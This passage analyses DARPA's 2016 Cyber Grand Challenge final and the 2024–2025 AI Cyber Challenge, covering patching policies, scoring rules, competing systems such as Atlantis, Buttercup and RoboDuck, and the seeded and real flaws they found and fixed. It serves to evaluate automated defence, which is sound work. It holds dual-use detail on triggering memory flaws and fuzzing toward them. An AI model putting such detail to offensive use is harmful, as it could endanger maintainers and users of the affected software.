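Installing a filter also took a service offline for a round, just as a patch did, so the defender gave up two rounds of service to stop an exploit that was losing it 100 points a round. It came out ahead only if the exploit would otherwise have worked for four more rounds. The defender never repaired the overflow, and the filter worked only because the secrets were always at known addresses. Only two teams used filters. The others feared a performance penalty they could not measure beforehand, and Team Shellphish report that one service's filter could slow down a team's other services.

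### Mechanical Phish's patching record

Before the final, Shellphish considered four policies: never patch, patch when attacked, patch after attacking, and patch everything. Patching when attacked looked best in theory, but the machine had to detect exploits against it. Crashes were a poor sign of an exploit, and replaying recorded traffic to look for attacks was difficult because the programs behaved in complicated ways. Mechanical Phish could not have found attacks this way after the first 15 rounds, because it stopped analyzing traffic. A bug made it download all the recorded traffic every minute, which overloaded the analysis task.

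The team chose to patch everything. It expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, because entrants in the qualifier had crashed roughly that share and its own system was exploiting a similar share of DARPA's samples. On that assumption the choice was sound. If rivals can exploit 57 of the 82 programs, patching all 82 becomes worthwhile when it prevents about three rounds of exploitation for each of the 57.

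Rivals exploited far fewer programs than Shellphish had expected, and its patches were worse. In rehearsals on the qualifier's programs, fewer than 2% of patches had broken a program or slowed it unacceptably, so the team dropped most of its testing. In the final, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches (22%) for these faults. A timing bug also made it submit different versions of the same patch in successive rounds, and each version caused its own outage. It made 107 submissions, and Shellphish estimated that it lost about 17,000 points from the outages alone.

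Mechanical Phish's worst stretch began in round 39, when it patched a program called NRFIN_00066. Over the next two rounds, the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed. The system classified those patches as bad and withdrew them all, which caused more outages. It scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 in rounds 40 to 42, while an idle machine would have earned 2,900 in each round.

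Team Shellphish call this "cross-talk" in the organizers' measurements and say that DeepRed and CodeJitsu reported similar trouble to them. Price and colleagues describe what looks like the same incident, without naming the team, and attribute it to a self-inflicted overload in which one service used so much processor time that it left too little for the others on the same machine. The two accounts are compatible. One bad patch slowed the other services on the machine, and the system could not identify which patch was responsible.

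Other teams made different mistakes. Price and colleagues describe one that patched only after signs of compromise, which was the right policy, but left its patches in place even when they had reduced availability to zero. Its developers had removed, at the last minute, the code that dealt with this.

### What other policies would have earned

Team Shellphish later recalculated their score under the policies they had not chosen. For a machine that never patched, they assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, the exploit would hit Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. For an idle machine, they made the same assumption and also removed all the points earned from attacks.

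| Policy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything early (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack first, then patch | 271,506 | 1st |

A machine that connected to the game and did nothing else would have beaten Mechanical Phish and taken its $750,000 third-place prize. The outside analyst who calculated a flawless score of 568,800 from the raw data separately estimated that an idle machine would have scored 258,500, also enough for third place. His figure is higher because he counted a program as exploited only in rounds when an exploit succeeded against at least one competitor.

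Mechanical Phish would have scored 11,387 points more by attacking and never patching than by doing nothing. Its 402 successful attacks were therefore worth about 28 points each, while an untouched program earned 200 points a round. Mechanical Phish made more successful attacks than any other machine, but they contributed less than 5% of its score.

Team Shellphish call these alternatives fantasy and point out that every team could find some, especially Mayhem if it had not broken down. They and the outside analyst both worry that a team might have held back an exploit, or launched it without success, because every rival had already patched, even though it would have worked on an idle machine. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, since ForAllSecure patched only 10 programs. Settling the question would require rerunning all the submitted exploits, which the outside analyst had not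 done. He also had not audited the organizers' scores for each round.

The recalculations also leave the rivals' scores unchanged, although they would have gained up to 33 more points for each successful attack on a less protected Mechanical Phish. Those points are very unlikely to change the second place for never patching, which has a margin of about 5,000 points. The first place is less certain, because its margin over Mayhem is 1,464 points and about 44 more successful attacks by Mayhem would have erased it. The idle machine's third place is uncertain for a different reason. The rivals would have kept any points they lost to Mechanical Phish's attacks.

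### Was patching a bad bet?

Team Shellphish conclude that because exploits succeeded against so few programs, patching everything was "unequivocally the wrong choice." That choice was wrong for Mechanical Phish, but the small number of exploits does not fully explain why.

An idle machine would have earned 284,400 points if no one had exploited its programs. The outside analyst estimated that it would have earned 258,500, and the 25,900-point difference means 259 exploited rounds, counting each program separately. The 20 exploited programs averaged about 13 such rounds each, well above the break-even point of eight. A machine that patched all 82 programs early, once each, with perfect patches, would have earned about 268,000 points without attacking anyone, roughly 9,500 more than the idle machine. A machine that patched only the 20 exploited programs, right after the first attack on each,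 would have earned about 278,400.

Good patches were therefore worth having even with DARPA's penalty for downtime, but only by a small margin. If the patches had lowered availability to 0.95, the machine that patched everything would have scored about 256,000 points, slightly fewer than the idle one.

The teams' actual losses show how much protection they bought. Team Shellphish counted them from the official data.

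| Team | Programs on which rivals exploited it | Exploited rounds, summed over programs |
|---|---|---|
| TECHx | 14 | 61 |
| Shellphish | 12 | 68 |
| DeepRed | 15 | 87 |
| CodeJitsu | 16 | 104 |
| Disekt | 17 | 127 |
| ForAllSecure | 16 | 160 |
| CSDS | 18 | 189 |

Mechanical Phish suffered 68 exploited rounds, while an idle machine would have suffered about 259. By that measure, its defenses saved it around 19,000 points, slightly more than the 17,000 it lost to outages. It still scored 12,600 points less than it would have if it had never patched, so most of that shortfall must have come from patches that broke or slowed its programs. This inference is rough because the two estimates count exploited rounds a little differently.

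TECHx did better, with the fewest exploited rounds and second place overall. Team Shellphish guess that it could tell when it was under attack and patched only then. This is at least partly inconsistent with the log, in which TECHx took five of the ten opening programs offline in round 2, before it could have seen a successful exploit. Team Shellphish also suspect that TECHx had better patches, which may explain more of its success.

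The organizers also chose the scoring penalties, and different ones could have changed the ranking. If outages had carried no penalty, Mechanical Phish would have gained about 17,000 points and Mayhem, with its 10 patches, perhaps 2,000, which would have left the two almost level. A compromise carried a smaller penalty of 100 points, and it ended with the round because the programs stored nothing that an intruder could alter for later. An intruder on a real server may copy a customer database or install a way back in, which does more harm than a five-minute outage.

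*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019), a survey of ways to measure security, offers two readings of the do-nothing result. Perhaps automated patching harmed availability so much that it wasn't yet viable, or perhaps any method that reduces security to a single number can reward bad security. The evidence gives some support to both. A 22% failure rate would be unacceptable under almost any scoring system. But the organizers also chose to let an unrepaired program earn full marks as long as no rival could exploit it, which made doing nothing look much better than it would against more capable attackers.

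Price and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that because there were so few exploits, patching in response to attacks would have scored higher than patching in advance. They add that running the organizers' own exploits in the final, as in the qualifier, might have given teams more reason to defend and shown their patching ability better.

The outside analyst defended the design even though he had found the do-nothing result himself. He argued that general protections against exploits already existed, and that DARPA wanted machines that could analyze a particular flaw well enough to repair it. Without the organizers' exploits, only machines with both a proof and a patch could score well consistently. He took the idle machine's high place as a sign of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the seven systems were, and he expected the advantage of doing nothing to fade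 as systems improved.

He was probably right about better systems, because more exploits would have made it riskier to leave programs unpatched. He was less convincing about what the scoring rewarded. In round 2, DeepRed exploited CROMU_00064 on all six rival machines and earned the maximum 400 points. Its own copy was still the flawed original, safe only because no other machine had found an exploit yet.

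## How the AI Cyber Challenge was built, and its 2024 semifinal

A machine that did nothing would have finished third in the 2016 final but scored zero in the AI Cyber Challenge, where a system earned points only by submitting something correct, such as an input that triggered a flaw or a patch that removed one. The organizers wrote their own inputs to trigger the flaws they had planted and tested patches against those inputs, so a good patch counted even if no rival had found the flaw.

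### Real projects and language models

The new systems received the source code of real projects instead of small compiled programs, and they returned changes to that code, the form a maintainer would want. The final's projects ranged from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads photo metadata, to Wireshark, a network analyzer with 4.9 million lines, according to Zhang and colleagues. Size alone made the work harder because a system had to rebuild the program to test a patch, and one Wireshark challenge took 492 seconds to build.

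Adding Java extended the competition beyond memory corruption. Java checks every array access, so the overflow in `read_name` would stop a Java program with an error instead of overwriting memory. But a Java program can still write outside the intended folder when given a crafted file name, or run part of a user's input as a command. The final included both flaws, and its seeded vulnerabilities covered 34 types.

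The partner companies supplied the language models. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for development alone.

### What the contest lost without attackers

Each system worked only on its own copies of the projects. No system had to turn a crash into an exploit, the step where Mechanical Phish had failed most often in 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge therefore gives no direct evidence on how much language models speed up that step.

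Teams did not have to race an attacker either. In the 2025 final, a patch lost value gradually and still earned half its points at the deadline, up to 12 hours after the challenge began. Against a live attacker, a patch that late might be worthless. Patching also caused no outage, whereas in 2016 the outage penalty had made it hard to decide whether to patch.

The competition kept a small element of attack in how the organizers tested patches. One team's PoV could show that another team's patch was inadequate, which lowered the patching team's accuracy, according to *AIxCC finals*, an article by Trail of Bits, the New York security company that came second. Trail of Bits deliberately submitted PoVs that might do this, though it could not see the other teams' patches.

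Dropping the attacks also removed teams' reason to plant traps or back doors, as some had in 2016. The rules banned "Superman" defenses, which hide a flaw in unrealistic ways. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of a program that releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but no maintainer would want that patch.

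### The August 2024 semifinal

The semifinal used five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite, the software-building tool Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Each team's system ran on three 64-core machines without internet access. Its only outside help came from approved language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) banned models that teams had trained themselves.

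The organizers replaced each project's history with one large starting version followed by a series of small changes, called commits, each of which introduced at most one seeded flaw. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a PoV, name the commit that introduced it, and name the sanitizer that would catch it. A sanitizer is checking code that developers build into a program for testing, which stops the program and reports the error as soon as something goes wrong, such as when `read_name` writes its 17th byte.

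Together, the systems found 22 seeded vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them, 11 in C and 4 in Java. DARPA reported that they found at least one in each of the five projects and patched at least one in every project except one. The organizers had seeded 59 vulnerabilities, according to *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, so the systems found 37% of them and patched 25%.

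The number of competing teams is usually given as 42, but DARPA received "nearly 40" systems and Trail of Bits (2024) counted 39 teams in the semifinal. The totals combine every team's results, so they overstate what any one system could do. The bar for the final was also low. DARPA explained that a finalist had to have found more than one flaw, in more than one class. Theori, a company based in Austin, says in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that its system came first.

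Some failures came mainly from engineering problems rather than difficulty finding bugs. lkmidas recalls that each project lasted about four hours, and that 42-b3yond-6ug's system did nothing on one or two of them because of errors while building the code. Yet the same system was the only one to find a flaw in the Linux kernel. The 37% therefore reflects unreliable engineering, a tight time limit and small budgets as well as the difficulty of the flaws.

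Team Atlanta's system found one bug that had not been seeded, a real flaw in SQLite. It was reported to the project through the usual process, and by August 16, days after the contest, the developers had fixed it in their main development version, according to Wheeler's (2024) post to a security mailing list, *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*. Although this was a single bug, the system's finding led maintainers to fix software that people use.

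### Why patches had to wait for a PoV

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only with an identifier for the flaw, which the scoring server issued only after the system's own PoV had scored. As Zhang and colleagues note, a system that was good at repair but poor at discovery therefore had little to repair. The scoring formula increased this disadvantage because it counted patch points in full but took a logarithm of discovery points, so each further discovery added less.

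The rule also makes the 25% a misleading measure of repair, because the systems could not try to patch the 37 flaws that none of them had found. They patched 68% of the 22 flaws they did find. Outside the contest, the people who repair a flaw often learn of it from someone else, so one system need not do both the finding and the repair.

The final allowed patches without PoVs. After each challenge closed, the organizers collected every team's working PoVs, added their own, and grouped them by flaw. A patch had to build, pass every functional test, and stop all the PoVs for at least one flaw. For example, a patch to `read_name` that rejected only 200-byte messages would stop its own team's PoV, but it would fail if another team had submitted a 300-byte message. Trail of Bits welcomed the change in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because it rewarded patches that addressed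 the cause instead of filtering out one input.

A patch still earned points only if a team or organizer had a PoV that triggered the flaw it fixed. A correct patch for any other real flaw earned nothing and counted as an error.

### The final's challenges

The final opened on June 26, 2025, after three unscored practice rounds, and ran for about 143 hours. Teams could not touch their systems during that time. By Zhang and colleagues' count there were 48 scored challenges, with 63 seeded vulnerabilities among them, and they came in two kinds:

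- In a full scan, which imitated the release of a new version, a system had 12 hours to search all the code. There were 16 of these.
- In a delta scan, which imitated the merging of a proposed change, it had 6 hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. There were 32 of these.

Delta scans better match the defender's strongest position, which is searching code before its release. The changes with seeded flaws were fairly small, from 163 to 1,407 lines. Eight of the 48 challenges had no seeded flaw, and one of these had a change of more than a million lines. Unlike the 2016 machines, a system therefore could not assume there was something to find.

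Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that passes raw bytes to some part of the project. A harness for `read_name` could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_name((const char *)data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. Only flaws that a harness could reach counted, so the systems could use the harnesses to decide where to look, but the harnesses also limited what they could find. The organizers took most of this setup from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Five other challenges had no harness, and the organizers did not score them.

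The final no longer included the Linux kernel as a target. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models in the scored round. If a team exceeded either budget, its later submissions did not count. By lkmidas's estimate, these budgets were hundreds of times larger than the semifinal's, so any improvement between the two events reflects more money and easier targets as well as better methods.

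### How the final scored a flaw

| Submission | Most points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | Trigger a crash or similar fault reliably |
| Patch | 6 | Stop all known PoVs for a flaw and pass the functional tests |
| Alert review | 1 | Say correctly whether a reported flaw is real |
| Bundle | 4, or 7 with an alert | Link the PoV, patch and alert that concern the same flaw |

The alerts imitated the warnings of static analyzers, tools that look for flaws in code without running it. Developers receive many such warnings, and a large share can be false. The organizers sent 13 alerts during the final, 5 of them false.

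PoVs, patches and alert reviews lost value over time, and each challenge's total was then multiplied by a figure for accuracy:

```
time factor     = 0.5 + time left / (2 × total time)
accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4
```

Here *r* is the share of a team's counted submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system works on a delta scan with one flaw and no alert. It submits a PoV after 1.5 hours, when the time factor is 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. It submits a patch after 3 hours, when the factor is 0.75, and earns 4.5 points. Linking the two earns half their combined points, about 3.1, for a total of about 9.4. If the system had linked the PoV to a patch for a different flaw, it would have lost points equal to the bundle's value.

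If the system also submitted two useless patches, three of its five submissions would be accurate. Then *r* would be 0.6, the accuracy factor would be 0.974, and the total would fall only to about 9.1. With seven useless patches, it would fall to about 7.1. The rules penalized moderate error very lightly. A maintainer would probably consider it a much bigger problem if two of every three patches from a tool were useless.

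Duplicate PoVs carried no accuracy penalty because they helped to test patches. A patch that built but failed the functional tests earned no points, but it did not count as inaccurate, since developers routinely revise a change after a failed test. Duplicate patches did count against a team, so every finalist needed a way to tell whether two crashes had the same cause.

### One seeded flaw, step by step

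Shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy of about 19,000 lines of code, contained five seeded flaws in the final. All five were heap overflows in `json_parse_ex`, a long function that reads JSON-formatted text. They resembled the overflow in `read_name`, except that the program wrote past the end of memory it had allocated while running.

Zhang and colleagues report that the contest logs are too incomplete to show exactly how a system handled a particular flaw. But Kim and colleagues describe the steps that Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, took with any C project, and those steps can be applied to one of the five.

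1. **Prepare.** Atlantis starts a separate manager for the project, builds the code in several versions for different tools, and assigns part of the remaining budget.
2. **Find a candidate.** Language models and static analysis look for suspicious code, such as a write to memory without a length check. Fuzzers start as well and do not need a candidate.
3. **Generate an input.** The fuzzers alter JSON samples, while models write scripts that produce new ones. Ordinary fuzzing can trigger these flaws, because the organizers meant them to test repair and the sorting of duplicates more than discovery.
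4. **Confirm the crash.** The manager runs the input again in a copy of the organizers' environment. It then compares the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at the crash, with those of earlier crashes. This is the hard part here, since the five flaws are in the same function and differ only by line number. Some finalists' systems grouped crashes too coarsely and treated separate flaws as one.
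5. **Submit the PoV.** If the crash looks new, the manager submits the input at once, because its value is falling, and asks for a patch.
6. **Analyze the cause.** The patching programs read the sanitizer's report and the surrounding code. For this flaw, the report leads almost directly to the missing check.
7. **Write and test the patch.** A model adds a boundary check. Atlantis rebuilds the program, reruns the PoV and runs the project's tests. If something fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.
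8. **Submit and bundle.** The manager checks the patch once more, submits it and links it to the PoV. If an earlier patch already stops this PoV, a second one could count as a duplicate.

The last step matters for shadowsocks because one patch can repair all five copies of the mistake. The models in three finalists' systems recognized the repeated pattern, so those systems repaired copies for which they had no PoV.

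### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta built Atlantis on the view that a technique is worth including if it finds something the others miss. Atlantis ran three fuzzing engines side by side on C code and let them share useful inputs. It also used symbolic execution, fuzzing aimed at chosen lines of code, and several kinds of model-written input. For repair it had eight agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and choose its next step based on the results. They included two existing coding agents and one built around a model the team had trained to find relevant code. Atlantis stopped searching for a patch once any agent produced a valid one. Each project ran on its own machines, so a failure in one project would not stop the others.

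Trail of Bits gave its system, Buttercup, a more fixed workflow. Its engineers divided the job into well-defined steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short, mainly to write inputs and patches. Separate agents worked out the cause of a vulnerability, gathered code, wrote the patch and reviewed failed attempts. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-priced ones to be good enough for small, clear tasks.

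Kim and colleagues give each system's spending in the final:

| System | Computing | Language models | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | 4.1 billion |
| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | 12.8 billion |
| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | 2.1 billion |

Buttercup sent its models three times as much text as Atlantis did, but Trail of Bits paid less for model use. Counting both input and output, it paid about $1.60 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with $6.20 for Atlantis and $5.20 for RoboDuck.

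RoboDuck, Theori's system, relied most on language models. Static analysis and language models proposed many possible bugs, a filter ranked them, and agents tried to prove and repair the most promising. Theori (2025) says that RoboDuck was the only finalist system with a complete process for producing PoVs without fuzzing or symbolic execution, though it also ran fuzzers. In an example from Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot*, one agent checked a doubtful report of a heap overflow in SQLite and added detail. Three more agents then tried to trigger the flaw in parallel, and the system stopped the other two when one succeeded. Theori thinks a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding this bug without guidance on what to look for. The example shows how reading code can replace a blind search, though Theori chose it and would naturally pick a success.

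The teams also disagreed about patching without proof. Atlantis and Buttercup submitted patches only for flaws they had triggered, and Team Atlanta had disabled Atlantis's ability to submit patches without a PoV. RoboDuck could submit up to two unproven patches for each one backed by a PoV, after waiting at least 45 minutes in case a PoV turned up. Patching without a PoV appeals to defenders because they can add a missing length check without ever making the program crash, while an attacker needs an input that works. But without a PoV, the defender has much weaker evidence that the check was needed or that it is in the right place.

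## The August 2025 final: what was found, fixed and missed

On August 8, 2025, DARPA announced that the seven systems in the AIxCC final had together found 54 of 70 seeded vulnerabilities and patched 43. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported these results as 77% and 61%. The organizers then reviewed their records and decided that the final had contained 63 seeded vulnerabilities, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. Both totals remain in published sources. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode released that September, gives 70, while ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the announcement from the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, now gives 63.

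### How many flaws the systems found

The total of 63 is the better figure, because Zhang and colleagues also count 63, working from the contest's database with the organizers' help. The correction removed seven flaws from the list but left the number found at 54, so no system had found those seven, and the percentages rose only because the list got shorter.

The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 their systems found and 68% of all the seeded flaws. DARPA's corrected announcement also incorrectly gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that teams patched.

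As in the semifinal, these figures pool every team's results. The winner, Atlantis, submitted 43 correct PoVs and 31 correct patches, counting both real and seeded flaws. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup, which came second, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19.

DARPA credited the systems with finding 18 real zero-days, six in C and 12 in Java, and with patching 11 of them. Carney, the contest's program manager, reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that all 11 patches were for Java code, so the systems patched none of the six C flaws. Three of the 11 patches came without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). The maintainers of systemd, which manages services on Linux, found and fixed one of the six C flaws themselves at about the same time.

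Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days, seven more than DARPA, across ten projects. Ten are in C and 15 in Java, and the systems patched 12 of the 25. DARPA made its count within weeks of the final, before disclosure to the projects was complete, so the later count is probably more thorough. The seven extra zero-days can't be the seven seeded flaws that DARPA dropped, because no system found those.

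Many of the 25 zero-days look fairly minor. At least ten of the 15 Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space, which can stop a service but does not by itself let anyone take it over. Four of the ten C flaws were arithmetic overflows, and two were buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. The zero-days are still better evidence than the seeded flaws in one respect, because nobody designed them for a contest. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other real flaws were in the 54 million lines of code.

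### What the 45 minutes and the $152 measure

DARPA's two most quoted averages are 45 minutes to patch a flaw and $152 per task. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, said on the agency's podcast that both were game-changing.

Carney lists 45 minutes as the average time to patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. According to the written announcement, teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. It is unclear from either source whether the 45 minutes began when a challenge opened or when a system found the flaw. Either way, they ended when the system submitted its patch, before any maintainer could have looked at it.

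The 45-minute average covers only submitted patches, so it also leaves out every flaw that no system patched. An easy flaw that five teams repaired probably counted five times. The scoring rewarded speed as well, and most teams submitted most of their work in the first quarter of the time allowed. The average is therefore a fair guide to how quickly a 2025 system could draft a repair when it could draft one at all, but it poorly predicts how long the next flaw would take.

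DARPA's figure of $152 "per competition task" is the average cost of one success, which according to Carney's slides means any PoV, patch, alert review or bundle. The average cost of working through one challenge was about $970 per team, since the seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models across 53 challenges.

At $152 per success, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes. The submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues publish exclude duplicates and imply only about 430 correct submissions. DARPA most likely counted duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. Without duplicates, the average success cost about $830, and a success could be as small as a correct verdict on one alert.

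For a defender, the cost per repaired flaw is a more useful figure. The seven teams together spent about $8,300 for each of the 43 distinct seeded flaws they patched. Their spending also covered the search for zero-days and a lot of repeated work, because several systems often repaired the same flaw. Efficient systems spent less per correct patch, about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta.

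None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems or the time a maintainer would need to review the patches. DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The $8,300 figure is still far below the largest bounties, but it is well above the smallest.

### Why Team Atlanta won by so much

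The points, penalties and spending in this table come from Zhang and colleagues. The numbers of correct submissions are calculated from their counts and accuracy rates.

| Team | Points | Correct PoVs | Correct patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 16.3 | $31,800 |
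| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta's score was almost 80% higher than the runner-up's, mostly because Atlantis kept working, according to Zhang and colleagues. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases over the 143 hours. Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup stopped gaining points after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth.

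The probable cause was a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Wireshark had 47 harnesses, each about 21 gigabytes once built, so the full set needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that did not manage its disks carefully could crash. RoboDuck also seems to have had trouble clearing finished work, because its logs show language models still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. Zhang and colleagues call these only the most likely hypotheses, since the teams had uploaded just some of their logs.

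Other teams had breakdowns too. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. It had found nearly as many flaws as Team Atlanta, with 41 correct PoVs to Atlanta's 43, but got credit for only three patches. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. Seven of the 63 seeded flaws were in that library.

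A small mistake could stop a system. In a practice round, Buttercup failed after three of 18 challenges because of a problem with the length of a file name, according to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. When the team reran the round, the system worked on all 18.

Team Atlanta had a similar scare hours before the deadline for the final. Atlantis was supposed to avoid changing harnesses when it wrote patches, and it identified harnesses by looking for "fuzz" in the file path. In a last test, the team noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in project names, so Atlantis would not have patched anything in those projects. The team fixed the code in time, although none of the projects in the final had such a name.

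Team Atlanta had also prepared for failures it could not predict. It built three bug-finding systems that shared little code and worked in different ways, so that a fault in one would leave the others running. This was expensive, and Atlantis cost more per point than Buttercup or RoboDuck. The expense was probably justified, because nobody could restart a crashed program during the contest.

Theori lost second place for a different reason, the penalty for inaccurate submissions. Before that penalty, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. The penalty took 16.3 points from Theori, and the lower place cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Only 20 of its 63 counted patches were correct, and most of the incorrect ones came in bursts on one or two challenges. Team Atlanta applies the accuracy formula to Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4% and calculates a loss of nearly 10% of its score.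 The actual loss was about 7%, because the organizers applied the formula to each challenge separately and most of Theori's errors were on a few challenges.

The ranking is weak evidence about which methods find and fix flaws best. Carney made much the same point on the podcast, saying that the scoreboard reflected what the teams did in the contest, not their real capability. Still, a contest has to reward systems that keep running, and any company that left one unattended would value that too.

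### How far ordinary methods would have gone

A system could miss a flaw because the flaw was too hard for it or because the system had run out of disk space. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes after the contest by testing standard methods on all 63 seeded flaws under good laboratory conditions.

Plain fuzzing, without language models, found 34 of the 63 seeded flaws. The fuzzer ran on each harness that could reach a seeded flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and the test was repeated three times.

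Two general coding agents attempted the repairs. One was a simple agent from Atlantis that searches the code and drafts a patch. The other was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both received the organizers' PoV and the crash report for each flaw. Experts checked the patches by hand and found that the agents had correctly repaired 36 flaws between them. Model fees were $222 for one agent and $120 for the other, but checking each agent's patches took one person a full week.

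Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such methods under real contest conditions would have finished in the top three. This is plausible given the scoring, because a flaw proved and patched within three hours could earn about 9.4 points, so about 23 such flaws would have beaten Theori's score.

The estimate still favors the ordinary methods. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses that the researchers knew led to a seeded flaw, while a contest system had to divide its time among 301 harnesses. The agents didn't have to find flaws, sort duplicates or share a machine with other jobs. Nobody has built the hypothetical system and run it unattended for 143 hours, which the final suggests would have been the hard part. On the other hand, the study's lead researchers include members of Team Atlanta, who had little reason to make the contest look easy.

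The official results are consistent with this. 42-b3yond-6ug's system relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models mostly to produce starting inputs. It produced 41 correct PoVs with $1,100 of spending on models, compared with 43 for Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400.

### What language models added

The comparison with plain fuzzing comes out very differently in the two languages.

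| Seeded flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by plain fuzzing in the later tests | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by contest systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

Plain fuzzing was enough to find three quarters of the flaws in the C programs. The organizers had designed many of these, like the five in shadowsocks, mainly to test repair. Fuzzing found about one in six of the flaws in the Java programs. These programs tended to need inputs with a strict structure, such as valid XML, and many of their flaws made the program run slowly or use up memory instead of crashing cleanly.

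Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing could not. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to language models. Three of the teams had added little except models to basic fuzzing, and all three found several such flaws. Two teams had also built directed fuzzers, which steer toward chosen lines of code, but in the delta scans these found no flaws that teams without them had missed. This is good circumstantial evidence for the models' role, though Zhang and colleagues did not test the systems with their models switched off, and several teams also had collections of sample files that the plain fuzzer in the tests lacked.

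Of the 22 extra flaws, 15 were in delta scans, where a system knew which lines had changed. A defender who checks every proposed change before merging it has the same advantage. An attacker can have it too if the project develops its code in public.

The totals also imply that plain fuzzing found two flaws that all seven contest systems missed. Systems missed many other flaws within reach of fuzzing because they mishandled them. In dav1d, a video decoder, one calculation produced a result too large for the space reserved for it. The most common sanitizer detects bad memory accesses and would not report this error. Several teams had included a second sanitizer that would, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly. A flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run with the same input. The organizers ran each PoV 100 times by default, but systems that tested their own PoVs only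 once discarded good ones.

### Two flaws in one change to curl

One change to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, contained two seeded flaws. Contest systems found one, and nobody found the other. Curl's lead developer describes both in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025).

The flaw they found closely resembles the one in `read_name`. Web servers sometimes name the software they run in a header called X-Powered-By. The change added code to curl that copied this header's value into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, so a server that sent a longer value would overflow the buffer.

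Plain fuzzing did not find this flaw. A fuzzer that alters bytes at random is unlikely to write the header's name correctly and then add a long enough value. A language model can read the name and the limit in the code change and write a reply that has the right header and a long enough value. The path from the harness to the new code also ran through a function pointer, so the program chose which function to call only while it was running. Conventional analysis tools can have trouble tracing such calls, but the contest systems worked out the path.

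The other flaw crashed a handler for a made-up protocol when the code used a null pointer, which points to no valid memory. The mistake was easy to see in the code, but to reach it, an input had to pass a check that involved AES encryption followed by Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A single wrong byte at any stage made the check fail. Randomly changed inputs had practically no chance of passing, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the models' small errors added up over the steps. The researchers suggest having ordinary software verify each step as the model goes.

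The only other C flaw that nobody found was also in curl. It was a nearly identical null-pointer mistake, in another invented protocol, behind a check that combined and shifted bits.

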